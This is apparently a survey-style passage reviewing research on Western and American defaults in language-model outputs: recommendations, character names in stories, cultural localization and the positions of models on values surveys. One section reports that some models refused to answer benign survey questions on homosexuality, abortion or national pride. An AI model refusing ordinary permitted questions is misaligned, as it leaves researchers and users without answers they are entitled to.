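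People also favor some regions over others when asked to choose a country. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people in the United States to pick a successful country and write about it. Of these participants, 47% chose a country in Asia and only 21% chose one in North America. Their choice of an Asian country is weak evidence that they assumed an Asian reader. The six models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose Asian countries even more often, between 57% and 100% of the time.

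The same models favored North America when asked to list ten famous Olympic swimmers and each swimmer's country. That is partly justified, since American swimmers have won far more Olympic medals than those of any other country. But when the researchers stopped asking for the country, the lists became even more heavily North American. Having to state a country may have led the models to vary their answers. This is only one task, but it suggests that tests like CROQ, which draw attention to the place, can miss a default that appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

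Requests for recommendations are a better test of unstated assumptions. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 more than 2,000 questions about products, universities and travel. They wrote the questions in English, with GPT-4o's help, to sound like different kinds of customers, such as those on a budget or those who care about the environment. They recorded the first five recommendations in each reply.

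Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions for a weekend getaway were all American cities. GPT-4o's top ten included nine American cities and Barcelona. DeepSeek favored European cities and suggested Paris in about half of its replies. All three models recommended Stanford more often than any other university, in 85% of Gemini's replies, 64% of GPT-4o's and 48% of DeepSeek's.

Rienecker and colleagues compare these lists with rankings of the world's best universities and most visited cities, and find many more American entries than the rankings justify. The rankings are less suitable for judging weekend trips, because most people spend a weekend close to home. A list of American cities is therefore a sensible answer for an American but a poor one for almost everyone else. The models seem to default to a user in the United States, which is a different error from overrating American cities.

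The results for phone companies support this reading. Gemini recommended Verizon in 88% of its replies and DeepSeek in 86%, although the questions named no country and the researchers were asking from Sweden, where Verizon does not sell mobile plans to the public. The models date from 2024. The wording may also have encouraged answers suited to Americans, who use the phrase "weekend getaway" more than most. But DeepSeek recommended Paris over any American city for a weekend away, and still answered the question about a phone contract as if the customer were American.

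## Characters and settings in generated stories

A model told only to "write a story" has to choose a name for the main character, a place for them to live and something for them to do. If the request mentions a country, the model also has to decide how much the story should depend on it.

### Stories with no requested culture

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending five short requests, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each to four models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. About half the stories (51.2%) featured a lighthouse, and 56% of Claude's had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Other characters were often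 clockmakers, bakers, fishermen or librarians.

All four are small models, but the researchers observed similar patterns in larger models from the same families. In an informal test reported by 404 Media, Grok and DeepSeek also produced stories about lighthouses and clockmakers.

The models did not get these habits from popular fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but only 2.7 times in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels, where "Elara" was practically absent. A name can also dominate a model's stories without being common in its training data. Both names were rare in the web text used to train OLMo. They were more common in its post-training stories, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words most typical of the generated ones.

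### Are the names Western?

Hamilton and Mimno did not sort the names by origin, which would be difficult. Neither Elias nor Elara, for example, is distinctively American. Elias is the Greek form of Elijah, and people use it in much of Europe, in Latin America and among Arab Christians. Elara is a figure in Greek mythology and a moon of Jupiter, but very few people have the name.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, then compared the characters' names with official records of real names. The English stories did not seem to follow American naming habits. None of their most frequent names was among the 100 most popular in US records from 1880 to 2008, and only 52% of their characters had a first name that appeared anywhere in those records.

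The most frequent names in the Spanish and German stories didn't match the most popular real names either. In French, Leo came first on both lists, but 16.6% of the characters in the stories were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French records.

This comparison tests a name's popularity, not its origin. US records include names that immigrants brought from around the world, and cover such a long period that recent fashions have little weight. Still, the results make it unlikely that the models simply copy the names Americans have.

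The most common names also vary by language. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five in all four languages, but any two languages shared, on average, only about nine of their 50 most common names. Luna was common in Spanish and Léa in French. When the researchers banned a model's 20 most common names, it often repeated new ones, such as Hemlock, and used far fewer real names.

All four of these languages are European. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) provides some evidence about others, from 108,579 names that a model generated for safety-training prompts in more than 30 languages. The most frequent were Elena, Sofia, Clara, Julian and Maya, and Elena appeared in 30 of the languages. The first four are familiar in several European languages, which suggests a European leaning. But Elena made up only 2.7% of the names, and the model used at least 535 different names in every language,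 so the repetition was much milder than in Hamilton and Mimno's stories.

Full names show a more mixed pattern. Voss reports in *AI Names* that Claude kept suggesting "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" for characters in novels, and named a spaceship pilot "Kira Voss" 31 times in 100. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* adds Amara Okafor, a name Claude also uses regularly, and Lena Petrova, which Gemini does. These surnames are Spanish, Chinese, German, Nigerian and Russian, so a count by origin would find no Western default beyond the usual share of European names. But the origin of a name doesn't show where the model has set the story, and people with this mix of names are more likely to work together in an American hospital than in one in Lagos or Chengdu.

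Some writers have noticed a Western default. In *Fabula* (2026), which describes the development of an AI storytelling tool, one writer deliberately gave no clues about the characters and found that they were "white and middle class". Another reported getting "Caucasian western culture names". These individual impressions don't show how often this happens.

The first names that models repeat most often seem to be a convention of the models' own. Many are familiar in Europe, but they don't match the names that people there or in the United States give their children.

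### Stories for 236 nationalities

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, tested how naming a nationality in the prompt affects stories written by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked for "a 1500 word potential American story", then replaced "American" with other nationalities. The model wrote 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories and another 50 from a prompt that named no nationality, for a total of 11,850.

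In a typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her small hometown. She learns that people are moving away or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organizes a community event that revives the town's spirit, and she decides to stay. In a story for Ghana, young people have forgotten their traditions because of smartphones and the attractions of the city, so the main character organizes a festival and teaches everyone the old dances.

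The researchers read the stories for four nationalities closely. The details varied much more than the way the characters dealt with their problems:

| Stories | Recurring details | Usual response to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| American | Small towns, trains, abandoned stations | A community event |
| Norwegian | Fjords, forest spirits, heroines called Freya or Astrid | Organizing the village, or making peace with oneself |
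| Palestinian | Olive trees, soldiers, protests | Standing together, often through art or festivals |
| Israeli | Olive trees, friendships between Jews and Arabs | A festival, shared artwork or storytelling |

The stories differ in some important ways. Many Palestinian stories involve war throughout, and some have no real resolution. In the Israeli stories, war is usually in the background, and the opponent may be a property developer. Some Indian characters want to leave their village to get an education, though many later return.

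Other details are clichés that a local reader might find odd. Freya is a rare name in Norway today, and forests of tall pines don't usually grow beside fjords. The plot isn't typical of Norway either. In the country's best-known folktales, a young man called Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom, rather than going back to save his village.

Rettberg and Wigers had wondered whether the model would apply American plots to every country. They point out that the shared plot, which has no romance, otherwise resembles those of films by Hallmark, an American television company. In a New York Times analysis of 424 Hallmark films, 40% had a heroine who returned to the small town where she grew up.

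This resemblance is suggestive, but the plot may have other causes. Developers train models to avoid violent and sexual material, which could favor stories with gentle conflicts and happy endings. The researchers also acknowledge that their prompt may have contributed. Asking for a "Norwegian story" invites a story about being Norwegian, and heritage and festivals are obvious subjects. The 50 stories with no nationality could help test this, but the researchers don't report separate results for them. Their evidence for a shared plot comes from one model and from close reading of stories for a few countries, with samples from many others. This evidence supports the claim that the stories are alike more strongly than the claim that their common plot is American.

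### Local details in a shared plot

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of adapting a story to a culture. In *templated localization*, the writer keeps the plot and changes the details. For example, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, gets too much change and returns the extra money. Biren does the same in Bangalore, but he buys a samosa after cricket practice. In *holistic localization*, the culture also affects the plot. Biren might be an auto-rickshaw driver in Mumbai who is almost home after a long night when he finds a passenger's bag and turns back to return it.

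To measure which kind models use, the researchers had five models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, write children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They trained a separate program to identify the nationality from the text, and it scored 0.97 out of 1 on GPT-4o mini's stories. The researchers then hid the words most closely associated with each nationality. Once they had hidden 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model that wrote the stories, the program did no better than guessing.

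The remaining text was also more alike across countries than the original stories were. Measured by shared four-word sequences, two stories about different countries were now 71% to 89% as similar as two about the same country. Phrases such as "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. Fifty-eight had a child who loved to play a sport, such as baseball for an American and cricket for an Indian. A school in one South Korean story was called Hanbok, after the traditional dress.

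These results show that a small set of words accounts for most of the obvious differences, but they don't prove that the plots are identical. The program was trained on complete stories, so it may have relied on names and ignored subtler clues. A program trained on stories with those words hidden might have done better. Even with the words hidden, two stories about different countries shared on average less than 4% of their four-word sequences, so the models were not filling in a fixed text. Children's stories on the same topic may resemble each other whoever writes them, and the researchers did not compare the generated stories with human ones.

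Even with these limits, the distinction shows what tests based on cultural entities can miss. A model that only replaces Mark's sandwich with Biren's samosa would look well adapted to India in a count of names and dishes. When one of the writers in *Fabula* asked for a Muslim character, the model supplied "a generic Muslim name" and added nothing else to the story.

Some of the local words are also stereotypes. Bhatt and colleagues compared the words with a list of national stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. In GPT-4o mini's stories, the words for 61 countries included at least one stereotype. For 42 of these countries, the stereotypes were neutral or inoffensive on average. The other 19, whose stereotypes were offensive on average, were mostly in Africa and West Asia. Stereotypes made up at most about 2% of the local words for any country, so a country's offensiveness score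 may depend on very few words.

### When a name changes the story

Models sometimes give a character a harder life because of the character's name. Naous and colleagues, whose Arabic sentence-completion test showed that models made little use of cultural clues, also asked models in Arabic for stories about characters with Arab and Western names. They compared the adjectives in the two groups using an *odds ratio*, which divides the odds of an adjective appearing in the Western stories by its odds in the Arab ones. A value above 1 means the adjective is more typical of the Western stories.

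In stories generated by the models, the word "poor" was more typical of those about Arab characters, and "wealthy" of those about Western characters. The models also used more words suggesting tradition for Arab characters, and more suggesting likeability and high status for Western ones. Many stories about Arab characters began by saying they were "born into a poor and modest family". Some of the examples came from JAIS-Chat, a model built for Arabic, so the stereotype isn't limited to American models.

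An odds ratio doesn't show how common a word is, so an adjective that appears in only a few stories can have an extreme ratio if nearly all of those stories are about one group. The researchers also looked for stereotypes among the 50 adjectives with the highest ratios and the 50 with the lowest. Their results therefore describe the sharpest contrasts, and most of the stories' vocabulary may differ less.

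*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) cites work by Rooein and colleagues in which children's stories about non-Western children also stressed traditional themes more often than modern ones.

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, looked for similar patterns within South Africa. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot the openings of two stories, one about a person getting out of bed and the other about collecting a school-leaving certificate, using 12 names that suggested different racial and ethnic groups. Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships, the poorer areas to which apartheid had confined Black residents, and hoped to escape hardship with their family's support. Characters with Afrikaner names, associated with white descendants of mainly Dutch settlers, were more likely to have a university place and a detailed plan.

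The researchers acknowledge that the study is very small. It has 96 stories, one for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, and the researchers interpreted them without counting how often each theme occurred. Some of their contrasts seem to mix the two openings. For example, they compare Mthokozisi Sithole, who makes his bed and prepares for the day, with Schalk, who plans his first year at university after finishing school. A story about a school certificate is more likely to include university plans, whatever the character's name. The pattern resembles the one in Arabic, but testing it requires a larger study that compares stories with the same opening.

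ChatGPT also appeared to default to the United States in one story, where it placed a character named "Sioux McKenna", the name of one of the researchers, in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged in, it placed the character in South Africa instead. Her first name may have led the model to choose the United States, since Sioux is also the name of a Native American people.

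### Stories about India

India is a harder test of local detail because customs vary so much within the country. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 parts of India checked 540 stories by six models, in English and Indian languages. They shared the characters' backgrounds and marked anything that seemed wrong. In an earlier stage of the study, a participant objected to a story that described khakhra, a crisp Gujarati snack usually bought ready to eat, as a freshly cooked breakfast.

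The checkers found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories. Errors were more frequent in languages with less text online and in stories set on the edges of cities. The error categories include bad grammar and faulty logic as well as cultural mistakes. A single error was enough for a story to count, and a story with one wrong detail may still portray the place well.

The researchers then turned the errors into questions to test whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge. On average, the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. So models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when writing a story. These averages don't show whether a particular model could answer questions about its own errors, but they suggest that knowledge tests can overstate how well models can write about a culture.

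Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, tested whether models can keep three Indian traditions apart. The first is the epic of Pabuji, a hero who protects cattle in the deserts of Rajasthan. Performers still sing it. The others are classical Tamil poetry about love and war, and Bengali folktales set in villages. Claude and Gemini wrote 54 short texts, and Rathore used a program to score how close they were in meaning to English versions of the originals, with 1 as the maximum.

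The generated texts were closer to their own tradition than to the other two, with average scores of 0.55 to 0.66 against 0.41 to 0.56, so the models had not reduced all three to the same Indian story. Rathore nevertheless argues that the models partly blended the traditions, because each model's texts for different traditions scored between 0.52 and 0.66 when compared with each other. It is hard to tell whether those scores are high, since Rathore doesn't give the equivalent scores for the original works. The scores also reflect subject matter and names, so a text that mentions Pabuji could score well without resembling the epic in any other way.

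Texts generated from Hindi, Tamil or Bengali prompts scored lower than those from English prompts. For the Bengali folktales, the score fell from 0.67 with English prompts to 0.39 with Bengali ones. The scoring program had learned mainly from English and compared the Bengali texts with English ones, so the drop doesn't show that the models wrote less authentic stories in Bengali.

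## Values and moral assumptions when no culture is named

A user who asks a chatbot whether children should learn obedience, or whether abortion can ever be justified, may get an answer that fits one society's values better than another's. Surveys record how people in each country tend to answer such questions, so researchers ask a model the same questions without naming a country and check which country's answers are closest to the model's.

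### The survey and its map

The usual source of data on values is the World Values Survey, which has been run around the world since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to ten of its questions to place countries on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from *survival values*, with priority given to economic and physical security, to *self-expression values*, such as tolerance and taking part in politics. It is based on questions about happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality and the country's most important goals. The vertical axis runs from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values and is based on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn.

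*Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats the map as a picture of how similar countries are, not as a ranking, and notes that some of the survey's questions are more about people's experience than their values. For example, a model has never signed a petition, so its answer to the question about petitions can't mean what the same answer means from a person.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, developed a way to place models on this map, and later extended the study to models from 2024. They started with ten answers from each of 393,536 people. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds answers that tend to go together, to reduce each person's answers to two scores, one for each axis. They then averaged the scores within each of 107 countries and territories to find its position.

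The researchers then gave each model the same ten questions, after an instruction such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They used ten versions of the instruction, including "a typical person" and "a world citizen", so that the result would depend less on the wording. Finally, they turned the model's answers into two scores in the same way, averaged them and measured the straight-line distance to each country:

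distance = √[(model's x − country's x)² + (model's y − country's y)²]

The two scores capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers. A model and a country can therefore sit at the same point on the map and still give different answers to several questions.

### Where the GPT models lay

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, followed by Andorra and the Netherlands. It was farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95), and its average distance from all the countries was 2.42. GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearest to Sweden and GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands. GPT-4 was nearest to Australia, at a relatively distant 0.86.

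The United States was not among the three nearest countries for any of these four models, so the result suggests a Western default but not a US default. All four leaned toward self-expression but varied more on the vertical axis, with no trend from older to newer models.

*Which humans?* (2023) reached a similar conclusion using other psychological tests. The models performed most like people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and the similarity fell as populations differed more from those societies (a correlation of −0.70).

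### Newer American and Chinese models

The GPT models all came from one American company, but *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models from American, French and Chinese developers. It used a different survey, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. The survey's 24 questions measure six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Luther and Brown added up the differences across the six dimensions, so their distances are on a much larger scale than those on the map.

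| Model | Nearest of the six countries | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 |

The eighth model, Mistral Large, was not close to any of the six. The two DeepSeek models were farther from China than from any other country, although their developer is Chinese.

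The comparison included only the United States, France, China, India, Iran and Japan. A model whose answers were most like those of Finns or Australians would still be matched to one of these six, and the United States might well be the nearest. The result for GPT-4 is also hard to reconcile with the map, where the GPT models were farthest from the group of African and Islamic countries that includes Iran. Which culture a model resembles seems to depend partly on the survey.

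Luther and Brown's second study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), compared models with only the United States and China, but asked the questions in both English and Chinese. The DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in both languages, while GPT-4.1 came close to China when the questions were in Chinese. The exact distances are not very stable. In the first study, DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to the United States than DeepSeek-V3 was, but in the second it was slightly farther away. Both studies adjust the scores to center on 50, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models and prompts the researchers include.

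Other studies have found differences between American and Chinese models. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models prioritize values such as "Autonomy", while Chinese models prioritize values such as "Harmony". In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two models from each country whether they agreed with statements from a debating website. For example, the American models tended to agree that "Unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as people in the two countries on all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions.

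That comparison used only the statements on which the groups disagreed, which exaggerates the gap between them. When Negru and colleagues used all the relevant statements and looked at each model separately, Qwen 2.5's answers resembled the Chinese survey results, but DeepSeek-R1's did not. Its answers were less accepting of hierarchy and more favorable to enjoying life than those of people in China. Both teams therefore agree that DeepSeek's answers are not especially Chinese, but the same isn't true of every Chinese model.

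### Twelve models on one map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test with 12 models and 88 countries. They could place ten of the models. Higher values of x mean more self-expression and higher values of y mean more secular. The last column, calculated from their coordinates, gives each model's distance from the average of the ten:

| Model | Developer's base | x | y | Distance from average |
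|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Phi-3 Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | 1.75 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 2.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 3.19 |
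| Qwen 2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 3.85 |

The average position is (2.97, 0.59). Nguyen and Ahmad compare it with a reference point from Tao and colleagues' study, (3.35, 0.50):

√[(3.35 − 2.97)² + (0.50 − 0.59)²] = √(0.1444 + 0.0081) ≈ 0.39

They conclude that models from several countries lean Western. They describe the reference point as GPT-4o's position in one passage and as the average of the GPT models in another. They place GPT-4o 0.80 from the average, which is still a short distance on a map where Tao and colleagues found GPT-4o 4.10 from Jordan.

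The average doesn't show how far apart the models are. Only Yi is within 0.39 units of it, and the typical model is about 2 units away. Very secular models, such as the two smallest versions of Qwen, offset more traditional ones, such as GPT-4o mini, so the average would look Western even if no single model did.

The models agree much more on the horizontal axis, where all ten fall on the self-expression side. This is the study's strongest evidence of a shared leaning, but that half of the map also includes Latin American countries such as Uruguay. On the vertical axis, the four Chinese models average 1.92 and the six American and French models average −0.29. Most of this gap comes from the two smallest Qwen models, so it is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

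### Noise in a model's position

Nguyen and Ahmad's main concern is whether these positions are reliable. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt, and then with 30 versions of the instruction. For each model and question, they compared the variation in the answers with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeated runs + variation across wordings) ÷ variation between models

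Variation here means the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically are from their average. For example, when GPT-4o chose the country's most important goals, its answers varied by 0.42 across repeated runs and 1.14 across wordings, while answers varied by 0.67 between models. The ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.42 + 1.14) ÷ 0.67, or about 2.3. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences the researchers want to measure.

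The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases (42%) where it could be calculated. Newer or larger models were not always more reliable. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the ratio for the small Qwen 2.5 3B never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different score for how justifiable homosexuality is under 25 of the 29 alternative wordings.

Even the tone of the instruction changed the models' answers. Some versions were friendly ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and others blunt ("Answer the following survey question directly and decisively"). Mistral moved by up to 2.41 units with tone, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. On average, both tones moved the models further toward self-expression and secular values.

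A high ratio means that the test is poor at distinguishing models from each other, but it may still distinguish the models from the people of Jordan or Libya. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the variation between models would be tiny and the ratio could be high even with little noise. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a particular model is "most like Finland", but less reason to doubt that the models as a group lean toward self-expression.

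### Models that refuse a question

Two of the 12 models have no position on the map because it requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions. AceGPT, which was trained further on Arabic text for Arabic speakers, never gave a usable answer about national pride in that test.

AceGPT could have been a test of whether training on Arabic text moves a model's position closer to those of Arab countries, but its answer on national pride was missing. As a rough estimate, Nguyen and Ahmad substituted a middle value, which put the model at about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They warn against relying on this position. Another problem is that AceGPT gave a usable answer about the importance of God under only 4 of the 30 instructions.

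The researchers suspect that safety training causes such refusals, since these questions are sensitive. AceGPT may also have refused because the question asks how proud the respondent is of their nationality, and the instruction doesn't assign the model a nationality. The researchers asked everything in English, so the test shows little about how AceGPT would answer an Arabic speaker.

### Why Chinese models might give Western answers

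Chinese and American models may lean the same way because they are trained on much of the same text, because their developers use similar post-training, or because the survey pushes any model in that direction. Nguyen and Ahmad favor the survey explanation, partly because Chinese models did not move toward China and AceGPT did not move toward Arab countries. But Chinese developers also train on a lot of English text, and AceGPT has no valid position, so these results fit all three explanations.

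Comparing base models with the assistants built from them would help separate the effects of training text and post-training. Post-training can't be the original cause of a lean toward self-expression that the base model already has, but it is the more likely cause if only the assistant has it. Negru and colleagues suspect post-training, but they did not test any base models. *Faithful or evasive?* cites research in which Chinese and American models grouped more by how developers had aligned them than by the developers' nationality, which also points to post-training.

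To test the survey's own effect, researchers could translate the questions, change the answer format and see whether the lean remains. They could also work out where a respondent who always chose the middle of the scale would appear on the map. Such a respondent would rate the importance of God at 5 or 6 out of 10, lower than the average in most countries, and so would probably look secular without holding secular views. This matters because models often avoid taking sides. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), Dang, Kieu and Masud report that 40% of a small Qwen model's direct answers to such questions were 5 or 6 out of 10.

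### Changing the order or format of the answers

Surveys usually make a model pick a number or an option, and trivial changes to how a question is presented can alter its choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions with data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with only a number instead of the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

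Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Khan and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which a model chose, for example, between saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not hold when the model could say it had no preference.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared small models' answers to 143 questions with people's answers, using the average squared difference. The United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When a Mistral model reasoned first and its replies could vary from run to run, its answers were 0.022 from Americans' answers, about as close as some Western countries are to each other. When it reasoned first but always produced the most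 likely next word, the distance was 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran.

Libovický also found that a model's answers can match a country's averages without being correlated with each other the way people's answers are. People who want religion to have a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. The correlations in the Mistral setup that came closest to the American averages differed from the American correlations much more than those of any two of the human populations differed from each other. A model's position on the map therefore doesn't show that it has the coherent outlook of someone from a nearby country.

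### Everyday dilemmas and written answers

Dang and colleagues turned the same ten values into everyday dilemmas to try to avoid refusals and middle-of-the-scale answers. For example, the model had to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with days off that employees could choose, instead of rating the importance of God. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each option.

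When asked directly about their values, small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 gave answers in the Western part of the map of cultural values. Their choices in dilemmas leaned further toward secular and self-expression values, which suggests that the lean isn't just a result of the usual answer scale. But the models had to choose between two options, another model had written the dilemmas in English, and the dilemmas may not measure quite the same values as the direct questions. When 65 people in Vietnam answered both, their direct answers clearly matched their choices in the dilemmas for only six of the ten values. Someone might, for instance, choose flexible holidays because they seem fair to colleagues, regardless of their own belief in God.

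Written answers are closer than multiple-choice answers to how people normally use a chatbot. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) compared the two in American and Chinese models, using a survey of workplace and social values. In the multiple-choice test, both groups of models differed from people in their own countries on every dimension, while their written answers differed on only some. The researchers trust the written answers more, although their sample was small. Because the methods disagree, a model's survey choices are a poor guide to the values it will express when a user asks for advice.

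### Metaphors for time, death and freedom

A model's cultural assumptions may also appear in the metaphors it writes, even when it isn't asked for an opinion. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt either asked for metaphors associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no culture. The model wrote 20 metaphors in English for each combination of concept and cultural condition, 600 in total.

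The researchers used another model to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings have similar numbers. They averaged the numbers for each group, then tested whether the metaphors with no named culture were closer to the American ones than to those of each other country:

| Concept | Significantly closer to the US than to | Significantly closer to another country than to the US |
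|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | – |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | – | Japan |
| Family | – | – |

The evidence for a US default is fairly strong for time and death, weak for freedom and absent for family. Of the 20 comparisons, six favored the United States, two favored another country and 12 showed no significant difference. The results for freedom and success barely reached statistical significance, and one or two such results in 20 comparisons could easily occur by chance.

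Stereotyping may explain part of the result for death. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it into the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. When it named China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Metaphors with no named culture rarely used such distinctive images, so they may be closer to the American ones partly because the model uses one fixed image each for India and China, and not because its usual way of describing death is American. Chang and colleagues tested a single model and did not compare its metaphors with any written by people, so it is also unclear how closely its American metaphors resemble those that Americans would write.

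## How training data and fine-tuning produce the default

Some models trained only on Arabic text still rank Western names and dishes above Arab ones. Naous and colleagues found this with CAMeL, their test built from Arabic posts with blanks to fill, and looked for the cause in the text used to train such models.

### Arabic text about the West

Researchers compared six collections of Arabic text that developers often use: Wikipedia, a crawl of the web, tweets, international news and two sets of local news. From each collection they built a *4-gram model*, a simple program that counts four-word sequences and fills a blank based on how often each word followed the previous three in the collection. If "lasagna" followed "today I made" more often than "mansaf" did, lasagna gets the higher probability. Because these probabilities come only from the text, comparing the six models shows how the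 collections differ.

"Having Beer after Prayer? Measuring Cultural Bias in Large Language Models" compared six language models, each trained on a different source of Arabic text. The models were tested on social media posts with a blank that called for an Arab entity. Their Cultural Bias Score is the share of Arab-Western pairings in which the model rated the Western entity as more likely to fill the blank. The model trained on Wikipedia scored highest, followed by those trained on international news and the web crawl. The models trained on local news and tweets scored lowest. Developers often treat Wikipedia as a high-quality source, so selecting text for quality could make a model more Western.

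Arabic text can be about the West, as much of Arabic Wikipedia is. Machine translation may bring more such material into the web crawl. Naous and colleagues cite research that found much of the web's text is machine-translated. If a website translates a collection of American recipes into Arabic, the dishes and the cooks' names stay American, but a developer who selects pages by language will count the pages as Arabic. Naous and colleagues also found that an English-like sentence structure in Arabic could make models favor Western entities more. This could be because translated text in the training data was often about Western subjects.

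The low scores for tweets and local news are harder to interpret. CAMeL's posts come from Twitter, so the tweets resemble them more than the other collections do. The three words before a blank may also be missing from a 4-gram model's training data. The model may then give every entity a probability of zero, and the formula doesn't count a tie as a win for the Western entity. A collection could therefore score low without containing much about Arab culture.

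### Languages with little text

The imbalance between languages on the web may also matter. Hindi, for example, has about 609 million speakers but makes up 0.2% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, according to figures that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues collected. In CROQ, their test of open questions about culture, the models named an average of 157 different countries or regions in English and 38 in Amharic. Across the test's 24 languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of places named was 0.84.

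A model can refer to a narrow range of places without favoring Western ones. In Amharic, 77% of the references were to places where Amharic is an official language. So a shortage of text in a language doesn't by itself produce a Western default, at least when the model has to choose a place.

Training data may put a culture at a disadvantage when models compare it with others. *DiSCo* (2026) made six families of models choose between cultures, and all six ranked Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam lowest. *DiSCo* attributes this to the makeup of the training data, which is plausible because the main languages of these places (Hausa, Amharic and Assamese) each make up less than 0.004% of Common Crawl. But these languages are probably also rare in the examples that developers use for post-training, which could have the same effect.

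### Arab names that are also ordinary words

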